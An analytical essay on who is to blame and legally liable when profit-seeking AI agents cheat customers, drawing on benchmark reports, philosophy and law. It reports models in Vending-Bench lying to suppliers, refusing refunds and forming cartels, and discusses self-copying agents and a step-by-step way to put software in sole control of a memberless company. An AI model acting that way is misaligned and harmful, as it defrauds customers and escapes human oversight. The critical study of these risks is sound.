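1. The designer chose the program's goal.
2. An agent that seeks only survival and growth will foreseeably break rules when breaking them pays.
3. The designer could have given the program limits, and leaving out a feasible limit is itself a choice.
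4. Anyone who imposes such a risk on other people without justification is to blame for doing so.
5. Therefore the designer is to blame for exposing the customers to that risk.

The conclusion is about the risk, so it would hold even if, by luck, no customer ever asked for a refund. If customers do lose money, they can blame her for the loss as well, since it is the kind of loss that made the risk unacceptable. The first premise is easy to accept here because she typed in the goal herself, but the others need more support.

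### Why an agent would break rules

The usual support for the second premise is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. One of its examples is a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win. The robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't win games while it is off. It also has reasons to acquire faster computers, which would help it find better moves, and to protect its goal, since it would win less often if someone changed it.

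Much the same reasoning applies to most other goals. Omohundro calls the results "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This reasoning does not favour honest ways of getting resources over dishonest ones. A rule against theft affects what the robot does only if breaking it would hinder the robot's goal more than help it.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog at Utrecht University, takes the claim to be that goals will always justify the means for such systems. That claim would be too strong for many systems. An ordinary chess program does not resist deletion, because it represents only the board and can only choose moves. A trained language model may not be maximising anything when it runs.

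These doubts don't help the refund program's designer much, because her program does compare expected balances each time it acts. She also made self-preservation and the pursuit of resources the program's goal, so nobody has to derive them from other goals, as Omohundro did.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider class of AI systems that pay for their own operation without human involvement. It focuses on agents with fixed goals such as long-term survival or steady revenue. Such an agent might start with legitimate work and then discover that spam or phishing pays much better. Unlike ordinary malware, it could keep refining these methods by watching what worked. Qu and colleagues therefore expect that even agents with a benign purpose may drift into crime if it keeps paying more.

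It is enough that the designer could foresee cheating of some kind, even if she did not foresee false promises about refunds in particular. Similarly, someone who leaves a hungry dog in a butcher's shop can foresee that it will take some meat without knowing which piece.

### The vending machine results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* provides some evidence of what AI agents do when given a purely financial goal. It is the current version of the simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept a customer's refund. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. The simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, so it has to survive as well as grow. Andon Labs deliberately added dishonest suppliers and unhappy customers who demand refunds. The instructions make profit the primary goal and include the words "You will be judged solely on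 your bank account balance".

Several models have responded by cheating. According to the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6's end-of-year notes listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and recorded savings of hundreds of dollars. When Opus 4.6 competed with three other models, it recruited all of them into a price-fixing cartel. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six competitive games. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

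Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in one run a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged these lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but claimed to be paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

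The table gives each model's average balance after a year alone, with its conduct there and in competition.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six competitive games |
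| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds |

These results support the second premise only with a qualification. All six models had the same financial goal but behaved very differently. A language model keeps habits from its training whatever its task, so telling it to maximise a balance does not make it an agent that seeks nothing else. The refund program has no such habits, so the premise fits it much better.

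Even a language model that behaves well may do so for poor reasons. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Opus 4.8 declined to cheat, it seemed to fear bad consequences, and that it speculated about how the simulation might punish it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If that reasoning was sincere, a designer who runs a real shop would have reason to prefer the earlier model's attitude, because its good conduct would not depend on customers' ability to punish it.

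The results also show that honesty need not be expensive. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra still finishes $381 ahead of Sol, although that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. A designer choosing between the two could hardly claim that she needed Sol, the model that lies.

Nobody lost real money in these simulations, so the fourth premise gives no reason to blame Andon Labs for running them. The tests are useful because they reveal the problem before it affects real customers. But someone who has read the results, then gives a language model a similar instruction and lets it deal with real customers, cannot use the excuse that its false promises were unforeseeable.

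### What a written rule secures

A designer who foresees the risk might try to address it with a rule. Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software from 2026, does this for an agent that must earn money to keep running. The agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, follows an initial instruction from its creator, and pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. At the next level down, labeled "critical", it is "seeking any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

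A successful automaton copies itself. It rents another machine, puts money in the copy's wallet and writes the copy's first instruction.

Unlike the refund program, an automaton has a written constitution of three laws in order of priority. The first forbids it to harm, deceive, defraud or steal from people, or to act when it is unsure whether an act would cause harm. This law overrides every other aim, including survival. The second requires honest work and says that the agent should accept death rather than break the first. The third forbids it to misrepresent what it does but allows it to guard its strategy from strangers. The agent can edit its own code but not the constitution, which passes to every copy.

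The second premise would not hold for automatons that always obeyed these laws, because an agent that would rather stop than steal does not seek only survival. A language model can also apply a ban on fraud to cases that the ban's author never imagined, which a fixed filter cannot do. The refund program cannot read, so the same text would have no effect on it.

However, the software does more to protect the law's wording than to make the agent obey it. Conway Research explains that the agent's creator can inspect every change to its code and that limits on the rate of change prevent runaway self-modification, but it describes no mechanism that would stop an agent from sending a fraudulent email. A law against fraud might make fraud rarer without ending it, as the instruction did in Anthropic's blackmail tests, especially when the agent's balance is low and only the law prevents it from getting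 its next payment.

Even a small failure rate matters when agents copy themselves. Suppose that 95 of 100 automatons obey the law and grow in number by 20% a month. The other five have found a profitable fraud, pass the method on to their copies, and grow by 50% a month. After 14 months there would be about 1,460 fraudulent automatons and 1,220 law-abiding ones, all with the same constitution. The growth rates are invented, but Conway Research itself says that selection pressure determines which lineages survive.

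Such agents might also be hard to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that a line of agents survives when new copies start faster than people can shut them down. The researchers think training in legal and ethical limits is useful because it narrows what an agent will do under pressure, but they don't consider it a complete safeguard.

These dangers are still partly hypothetical, because agents are not yet reliably good at earning money outside simulations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up real businesses and compete to make a profit. One business, which sells same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Agents that lose money at this rate won't fill the internet with copies of themselves, but designers who are trying to make such agents profitable cannot rely on them to remain unprofitable.

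The constitution therefore counts in the designers' favour, since it is a real attempt to protect other people and may prevent a good deal of harm. But it also shows that they had thought of fraud as a way for an automaton to survive, so they can't later claim that they didn't foresee it.

### When is it acceptable to leave out a limit?

The third premise may seem to make designers responsible for too much. People could always have taken another precaution, and we don't usually blame them for every one they leave out. For example, a passer-by who does nothing about a dangerous dog may not have done anything wrong.

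But a designer differs from a passer-by because she made the agent, gave it its goal and connected it to customers. What she left out determines what kind of agent she released. Similarly, someone who breeds a dog and lets it loose without a lead cannot claim that the lead just happened to be missing. The third premise also covers only feasible limits. For the refund program, these include setting refund money aside, sending complaints to a person, and switching the program off if unpaid refunds exceed a set number.

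The fourth premise raises the question of which risks are justified. Suppose that setting the refund money aside would cost the designer 500 pounds, and that without this precaution there is a 50% chance that the program will cheat 200 customers of 40 pounds each. By not setting the money aside, she would save 500 pounds but expose strangers to an expected loss of 4,000 pounds, eight times as much.

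If the chance of the same loss were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be only 8 pounds, and it would be hard to blame her for skipping the precaution. Drivers also expose strangers to small risks, but they mostly expose one another, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. The refund program's customers get nothing in return for the risk, because they could buy the same kettle from a shop that pays refunds.

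A designer might reply that no limit she can afford would make her program safe. In that case, she can decide not to release it. A program that distributes scarce medicine might still be valuable enough to justify some risk of broken rules, but a program that sells kettles is not.

### Putting software in charge of a company

Some designers may leave out limits because they do not want to be involved in what the agent does next. American company law may let them go a long way in this direction. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a technique for putting software in sole control of a limited liability company, or LLC. The owners of an LLC are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement says how to run it. The technique has four steps:

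1. The founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any machines it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so that the LLC has no members.

The software can use the LLC's legal powers as if they were its own, although it does not become a legal person. It does not need to be intelligent, so even the refund program could do this. It would have to keep a lawyer on retainer, though, because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit loses by default. The company would still be subject to outside regulation, and a state could try to dissolve it.

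The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would then have the other as its only member, with no human members in either. He also argues that the technique needs to work in only one state, because the others would almost certainly recognise the result. His claim is about what current statutes allow, and he accepts that legislatures could change them.

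LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that the technique for creating companies without human controllers works, and finds this alarming. LoPucki argues that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, because they would be harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. They could also hide what they are, since most American states will create a company without finding out who controls it.

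LoPucki adds that someone may set a vague profit goal to avoid liability. An instruction to defraud customers would be evidence against a founder, but if she tells her software only to make money, she can blame the software for any fraud.

This is a poor moral defence. If the founder chose the vague goal because she expected fraud and did not want to be seen asking for it, the vagueness makes her conduct worse. But a vague goal alone is weak evidence of that motive, since many honest businesses would also describe their aim as making money.

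What the designer keeps for herself may be better evidence of her purpose. Qu and colleagues describe three ways a designer could arrange an agent's money. Each copy of the agent could have its own wallet and keep all its earnings. All the copies could share one wallet with the designer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could keep enough to run on and send part of the surplus to the designer as a kind of tax. The tax would let her collect profits without controlling the agents that earned them. Someone who wanted to run an open-ended experiment would have little reason to choose this arrangement.

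### Three designers of the same program

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each release an identical copy of the refund program. Anna never thought about refunds. Ben tested the program, saw it make false promises, and released it anyway because fixing this would have delayed him by a month. Carla chose it because it would cheat customers without being told to. She put it in an LLC with no members and arranged to receive part of the profits.

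The customers lose the same amount in each case, but the designers would respond differently to a small update that made the program pay its refunds. If the update were free, Anna and Ben would install it, and Carla would not. If it cost 500 pounds, Anna would still install it once she understood what it was for, but Ben would refuse.

Carla is the most to blame, because her plan depends on customers losing their money. Ben doesn't want them to lose it, but he knows they probably will and cares more about avoiding a month's delay, which is disregard on any account of it. Anna's case is less clear. If she is a professional who has built shops before, she could easily have asked what the program would do about complaints, and her failure to ask suggests she cares too little about customers. If she is a 15-year-old trying out some software at home, she may deserve hardly any blame.

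Carla may still say that the program made the decision. King Henry II made a similar excuse in 1170, after four knights heard him rage about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and murdered Becket. Henry denied that he had wanted Becket dead, and historians cannot be sure what he meant. There is less room for doubt with Carla, because she chose an agent that would interpret her words in the worst way and could never ask what she meant.

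### Unpredictability and the responsibility gap

A more respectable defence comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do. If so, the makers and operators lack the control that responsibility requires, and the machine isn't responsible either. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems warranted but nobody meets the conditions for it.

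Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Sparrow argued that blaming the programmers for an autonomous machine's actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

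The comparison with parents doesn't suit the refund program. Parents do not give their child a single goal, and most of them spend years teaching her what she owes to other people. As an adult, she can reconsider what they taught her. The refund program has had no such education and cannot reconsider anything. Its designer can also know roughly what it will do when a refund would cost money, without predicting each message.

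Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons for whose actions nobody could fairly be held responsible. He did not offer this gap in responsibility as an excuse. If his reasoning is sound, a shop designer who expects nobody to be answerable for her program's conduct has a reason not to release it. If she releases it anyway, she cannot excuse herself by pointing to the gap she created.

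Blame is harder to assign when the designer has been careful. Suppose she sets the refund money aside, tests the program for months and can switch it off at any time. The program then starts persuading customers to accept vouchers instead of refunds, and later cancels the vouchers under a condition that nobody had noticed. She stops it within a day, but some customers have already lost money. She did nothing obviously wrong, and the program is not to blame.

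Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks deny that even this is a responsibility gap. In a 2023 paper, they argue that some harms are blameless, so nothing is missing when nobody is blamed for them. For other harms, the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, who should have done more to prevent them. They think the real problem is a control gap, meaning that the machine controls its behaviour less well than it morally should. Their solution is to build machines whose risks are acceptable, rather than to look for someone to blame afterwards.

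Their reply seems right about the vouchers. If the designer took every reasonable precaution, her customers were unlucky, as they would be if lightning had destroyed the shop's records. They may still be owed compensation, but that does not require blaming anyone. Peter Königs goes further in a 2022 paper, arguing that even if responsibility gaps exist, their consequences are less troubling than pessimists suppose, and that pessimists have not made clear when such gaps occur.

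Some customers will still want a person to answer for what happened. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a military commander could volunteer in advance to accept the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. This would at least make her think carefully before using it. But it is hard to see how signing an agreement could make her deserve punishment for something she had done her best to prevent.

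Maximilian Kiener rejected their proposal in 2022 and defended a milder one, in which people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, without accepting liability to blame. The careful designer could tell her customers that the vouchers were her responsibility, explain how the program came to cancel them, and apologise. This would give the customers much of what they want without pretending that she was careless. It would not be enough from Ben or Carla, who deserve blame whether or not they accept it.

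### When many people contribute

Most real agents have more than one designer. A company trains a language model, somebody else writes its instructions, and others provide the computers and the money. If the agent causes harm, each contributor can point out that it would not have happened without the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials.

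Some people deliberately build systems that make the problem worse. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes AI agents that run on secure hardware and create their own secret keys, so that even the people who deployed them cannot inspect them or sign in their place. Responsibility then spreads across model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and investors, none of whom can stop the agent. One such system, Spore.fun, has run language-model agents since 2024. They hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay for their operation, and breed successors. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, people usually put agents on such systems to earn money.

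The many-hands defence wrongly assumes that each person is less to blame when more people share the blame. If a third person joins two people who are planning a robbery, the first two do not each become a third less guilty. Kiener argues in a later paper that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap, because many people may be responsible for the same harm. On his view, the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice.

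We still have to judge each contributor separately. A hardware maker who sells the same chips to hospitals and banks has probably done nothing wrong. An investor who receives regular payments from a shop with hundreds of unpaid refunds, and never asks where the money comes from, is closer to the directors who ignored the report about their company's refunds. The person who combined secure hardware, a wallet and a profit goal so that nobody could intervene is more to blame than either of them, because she caused the lack of control.

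For a shop that runs on a language model, the first premise of the argument applies to both the shopkeeper and the company that trained the model. The shopkeeper chose the model and gave it the goal of maximising a bank balance. The company's training affects what the model will do to achieve that goal, which is probably why Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 handled refunds so differently. If both parties knew how the model treated customers and did nothing, both are to blame. If the company hid its test results, the shopkeeper has a partial excuse.

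After an agent has copied itself for several generations, it may use methods and instructions that its original designer never saw. Qu and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to trace a harmful act to a particular person. The designer is probably less responsible for the details. But if she released an agent that copies itself when it succeeds, and success means having money, she can expect later generations to be good at getting money, and she is responsible for starting that process without a way to end it.

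### Does being designed excuse the agent?

The refund program would be no more responsible for its conduct if it had arisen by accident instead of being designed. It is harder to say whether having a designer affects the responsibility of an agent that can recognise a customer's claim as a reason. If a designer gave the agent its character and aims, perhaps she, and not the agent, is responsible for everything it does.

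In Alfred Mele's best-known example, from 2006, a goddess called Diana designs a human being. She lives in a universe in which earlier events settle everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in 30 years, so she assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally. When the time comes, he thinks the matter over and acts on values he has never had reason to doubt.

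Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible, because Diana planned his act before he was born. But an identical man who grew from an egg that formed in the usual way, in the same kind of universe, would have the same thoughts and make the same choice. Some philosophers conclude that neither man is responsible, and that nobody in such a universe could be. Others, including John Martin Fischer, think that Diana's intentions make no difference to Ernie's responsibility. Mele does not take a side.

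Fischer's answer is more convincing if we consider Ernie's victim. If Ernie understands what he is doing to her and could have responded to her objections, she has the same complaint against him whether Diana made his egg or it formed by chance. If Diana made it, the victim also has a complaint against Diana.

In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would not be responsible for its actions, because of its history. They relied on Mele's account of autonomy, on which a person is not responsible for acting on values that someone implanted in her by bypassing her ability to assess them. For example, if a hypnotist gives a kind woman a murderer's values overnight, we should not blame her for what she does the next morning.

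However, the hypnotist overrode values the woman already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. It is more like a small child, who receives her first values before she can judge them. If she can later become responsible by reconsidering the values her parents gave her, it is not obvious why a robot that could do the same should remain exempt forever. Its responsibility would depend largely on whether its designer had left it able to reconsider its values.

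A designer can still make good conduct unfairly difficult. If she rewarded a language model for thousands of successful frauds during training, and it then found honesty almost impossible, the model would resemble the man whose squalid upbringing made respect for others overwhelmingly hard. The model might therefore deserve less blame, or none. The designer would deserve more blame because she had damaged the model's ability to do right as well as putting its customers at risk.

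The designer would deserve no less blame if the model turned out to be fully responsible. A shop owner who hires a known swindler to handle complaints, and tells him that only the takings matter, can't excuse herself by pointing out that he knew cheating was wrong. He was a bad person to put in charge of refunds because he would cheat customers despite knowing that.

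## Who is legally liable for what such an agent does

The owner who hired the swindler would have to repay his victims. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitor's clerk tricked a widow into signing her two cottages over to him. The House of Lords made the solicitor pay, although he had neither known about the fraud nor gained from it. But the refund program is not an employee and cannot own money or appear in court, so its customers have to find a person or a company to sue. What they must prove depends on the claim they choose.

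### The shop's own promise

The simplest claim is for breach of contract, which does not require anyone to be at fault. A customer who returns a faulty kettle has a contract with whoever runs the shop, so she can sue for her 40 pounds even if no human read her complaint. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can make binding contracts that nobody has reviewed.

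Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that contract law has never depended on what people privately intend. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had seemed serious. When a business uses software to trade, its decision to do so supplies whatever intention the contract needs.

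The business also cannot say that the software was speaking for itself. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay him the difference. According to Mondaq, the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute, but the refund case is also a simple consumer dispute.

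A contract claim is of little use if nobody behind the shop can pay it. The owner may have withdrawn the profits, or put the program in a company without members, as LoPucki feared. Customers would then want to sue someone who never promised them anything, such as a designer who sold the program to the shop or the company that trained its language model.

### Negligence and lost money

A customer who sues for negligence must show that the designer owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Carelessness is the easiest of these to prove against the refund program's designer. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people should take a precaution when it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. On the earlier figures, setting refund money aside would have cost the designer 500 pounds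 and prevented an expected loss of 4,000 pounds.

According to Lawfare, the law would expect even an inexperienced hobbyist to know whatever a reasonably careful developer knows, and following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry takes too little care. A hobbyist who has never heard of a standard safeguard may therefore be liable for leaving it out, even if she deserves little moral blame.

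A company that trains language models is harder to sue successfully. An essay in Noema argues that claimants must identify a well-established precaution that the developer omitted, and prove that it would have prevented the harm. A developer that did all the usual testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This is in tension with the rule that courts can hold a backward industry to a higher standard than its usual practice, but a court can apply that rule only if somebody can say what the industry should have done instead.

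The bigger obstacle is that the refund customers have lost only money. Everyone has a general duty not to injure people or damage their property through carelessness, but the duties that protect people from other kinds of harm are, as Lawfare says, more limited. The customers might use an exception for careless statements that somebody reasonably relies on, which was the basis of Moffatt's claim. A customer who believed the promise, stopped complaining and missed the deadline for reversing her card payment relied on it. But the exception works best against the business that made the statement, and she may never have heard of the designer.

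Judges limit claims for lost money because they fear that one careless act could make someone liable to countless people for unlimited sums. This fear does not apply to the refund case, which involves 200 known customers and 40 pounds each. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to prevent economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. If a model did something close to a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could also put her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. False promises of refunds would seem to qualify under both rules.

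Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ben's tests left a record of false promises that his customers could use against him, while Anna has no such record because she ran no tests. Courts could reduce this disincentive by treating the failure to test as negligent in itself. But Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits alone will not be enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

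#### California's rule about autonomy

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence can no longer argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor signed this rule as Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The refund program would probably count, because it has learned which replies end complaints.

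The section does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, about what they could have foreseen, and about other people's share of the fault. It may therefore be hard to tell the forbidden defence, that the program decided to do it, from the permitted one that nobody could have foreseen that it would. The careful designer whose program unexpectedly cancelled its customers' vouchers could still use the permitted defence in California. The original designer could also use it, but she would probably lose, because cheating of some kind was easy to foresee.

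### Defective design

If the designer sells the program to a shopkeeper who runs it unchanged, the customers might sue the designer as the maker of a defective product. In the United States, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. One alternative is a program that sets refund money aside, which could sell just as many kettles.

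American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, not as a product, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son became emotionally dependent on its chatbot and killed himself. A federal court in Florida let several claims go ahead, including claims about the product's design, without deciding whether the company was liable. The refund customers would also face a problem that the mother did not, because product liability normally covers injuries and damage to other property, not money that somebody failed to pay.

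The European Union's new Product Liability Directive also excludes purely financial losses. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A customer whose family photographs the program had deleted might have a claim under the directive, but a customer still waiting for her 40 pounds would have to rely on her contract or on national law.

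A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her more. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have eased fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognises by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* notes that claims outside the product directive now depend on 27 national systems.

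The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would fill the gap that these rules leave. It lists "financial or reputational injury" as a kind of harm. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the product, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The definition of "design" includes unexpected behaviours that appear in the finished system, so a developer could not say that the false promises were never part of the design.

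The bill would help the customers of the shopkeeper who bought the program. They could sue the designer or, if she were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the shopkeeper in her place. The bill fits the original refund case less well, because its provisions on defects concern the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and the designer in that case never sold the program. A court would have to decide whether letting the program deal with customers counts as distributing it. That question may never arise, since Congress had passed no statute on liability for AI agents when Dickinson Wright reviewed the law on 9 November 2026.

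### Treating the program like an employee

An employer has to pay for an employee's wrongs if they are closely enough connected with his work, no matter how carefully she chose and supervised him. Handling complaints is the refund program's work, so the connection would be easy to prove. But as O'Keefe noted, the employee must also have committed a wrong.

According to Dickinson Wright, the leading American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Dickinson Wright thinks this is bad for businesses, because they cannot claim that the program acted on its own. That is true of contracts, but in other cases, such as fraud, the rule may help them. An instrument cannot commit fraud, so the owner cannot be liable for fraud by the program. Customers would have to prove that a person knew the program's promises were false or did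 not care whether they were true, and perhaps nobody did.

Gervais and Nay, who would have courts attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it, propose five factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional:

- autonomy, meaning how far the system's conduct went beyond its instructions;
- persistence in pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its designers made it likely that people would rely on it;
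- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- the setting, with a lower threshold in fields such as medicine or where children are involved.

The refund program scores highly on the first three factors. Nobody told it to make false promises, it keeps making them for as long as they work, and customers rely on them. It scores low on the others because anyone can see from its accounts why it made the promises, and because its business is selling kettles. Gervais and Nay do not weight the factors, so a court would have to decide which mattered most. They also accept that conduct might count as intentional for one legal purpose but not for another.

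Two experiments support their claim that such conduct is predictable. In 50 trials, AI agents met repeated obstacles while working on a technical task, and none switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. The tests were small and artificial, and an AI system built and ran them with little human supervision. They show that a business should expect some deception when it lets such an agent bargain, which matters for negligence. They are weaker evidence that the agents deceive intentionally, as a clerk who commits fraud does.

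But attribution does not depend on that comparison. The solicitor in *Lloyd* had to pay because he had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients, not because he shared the clerk's guilt. The owner of the refund program has put it in much the same position. It would be odd if she could avoid paying by choosing a program that cannot understand what it owes customers over a clerk who can. The argument is weaker against a company that trained the program's language model, since that company did not give the program its job.

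### Keeping a dangerous animal

The law already makes some people pay for harm done by agents that understand no norms. In England, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the damage it does, however strong the cage was. Someone who keeps a dog or a horse and has not been negligent is liable only if, roughly, serious harm was likely because of some characteristic of the animal that she knew about. In 2003 the House of Lords applied this rule to horses that had panicked, escaped from their field and collided with a car. Their keepers had to pay the injured driver although nobody had proved them careless.

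This is an attractive model for AI agents, because a victim does not have to prove that the keeper was careless or that the animal meant any harm. Ben is like the keeper of a dog that he knows will bite. Anna's position depends on whether her program is treated like a tiger or like a dog, which nobody has decided. But the rules about animals cover injuries and damaged property, not promises of refunds, so a legislature would have to extend the rules before they could help the customers.

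AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* advises caution about relying heavily on tort law of any kind, because social norms about AI are still forming and judges without technical expertise could shape AI's development in unintended ways. These concerns are weaker for a rule limited to agents that trade with the public than for rules about AI in general, because people already agree that shops should pay what they owe.

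Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draw a different analogy with animals. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they start from medieval English law, which left most dogs alone, controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to exterminate wolves. They would classify AI systems by how much risk the systems pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

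| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told businesses that they could take a share of workers' tips | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with no human in control |

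An agent's category can change even if the agent does not. The refund program counts as a dog while its designer runs the shop. If she leaves it in a company with no members, it counts as a fox, or as a wolf if it has grown large enough to do serious damage. The Harvard group would keep ownerless, high-risk agents away from anything dangerous. Weinstock would also have such systems carry a digital dog tag that identifies the owner and lists what the agent may do. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests liability like that of companies, along with insurance pools or compensation funds.

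The dog tag might be the most useful of these ideas for the refund customers, who mainly need to know whom to sue. Someone like Carla would not attach one voluntarily, but banks and card companies could refuse to deal with untagged agents, which would stop her program from taking anyone's money.

### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

In 1840 an English court tried Catherine Michael for murdering her baby. She had given the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted Michael of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to be involved.

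The boy was what lawyers call an innocent agent. Someone who uses an agent incapable of guilt to commit a crime is treated as having committed it herself. The agent may be a small child, a person with a severe mental illness or an adult who has been deceived. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule about causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out an offence. The refund program isn't a person, so the rule may not literally apply to it. But if the program is only a tool, whoever uses it to cheat customers is still as guilty as a fraudster who writes false bills on a word processor.

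In either case, the prosecution must prove that the human had the state of mind the offence requires. Carla chose the program because it would cheat her customers, so she had that state of mind. This might be hard to prove if her only written instruction was to stay solvent and grow.

#### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for AI in 2010. The first, perpetration through another, applies the innocent agent doctrine to machines, so a programmer who designs a robot to burn down a factory is guilty of arson.

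The natural-probable-consequence model covers people who did not plan the crime but should have foreseen it. In Hallevy's example, a pilot tries to turn back from a mission because of a storm. The automatic pilot, programmed to protect the mission, treats him as a threat and kills him. If the programmers intended no crime, Hallevy would convict them only of a negligence offence, where one exists. If they had planned one crime and the machine also committed another, he would hold them responsible for the second as though they had known about it. The second rule is severe, because someone can be convicted of an intentional crime that he should have foreseen but did not. The Model Penal Code's drafters left this rule out.

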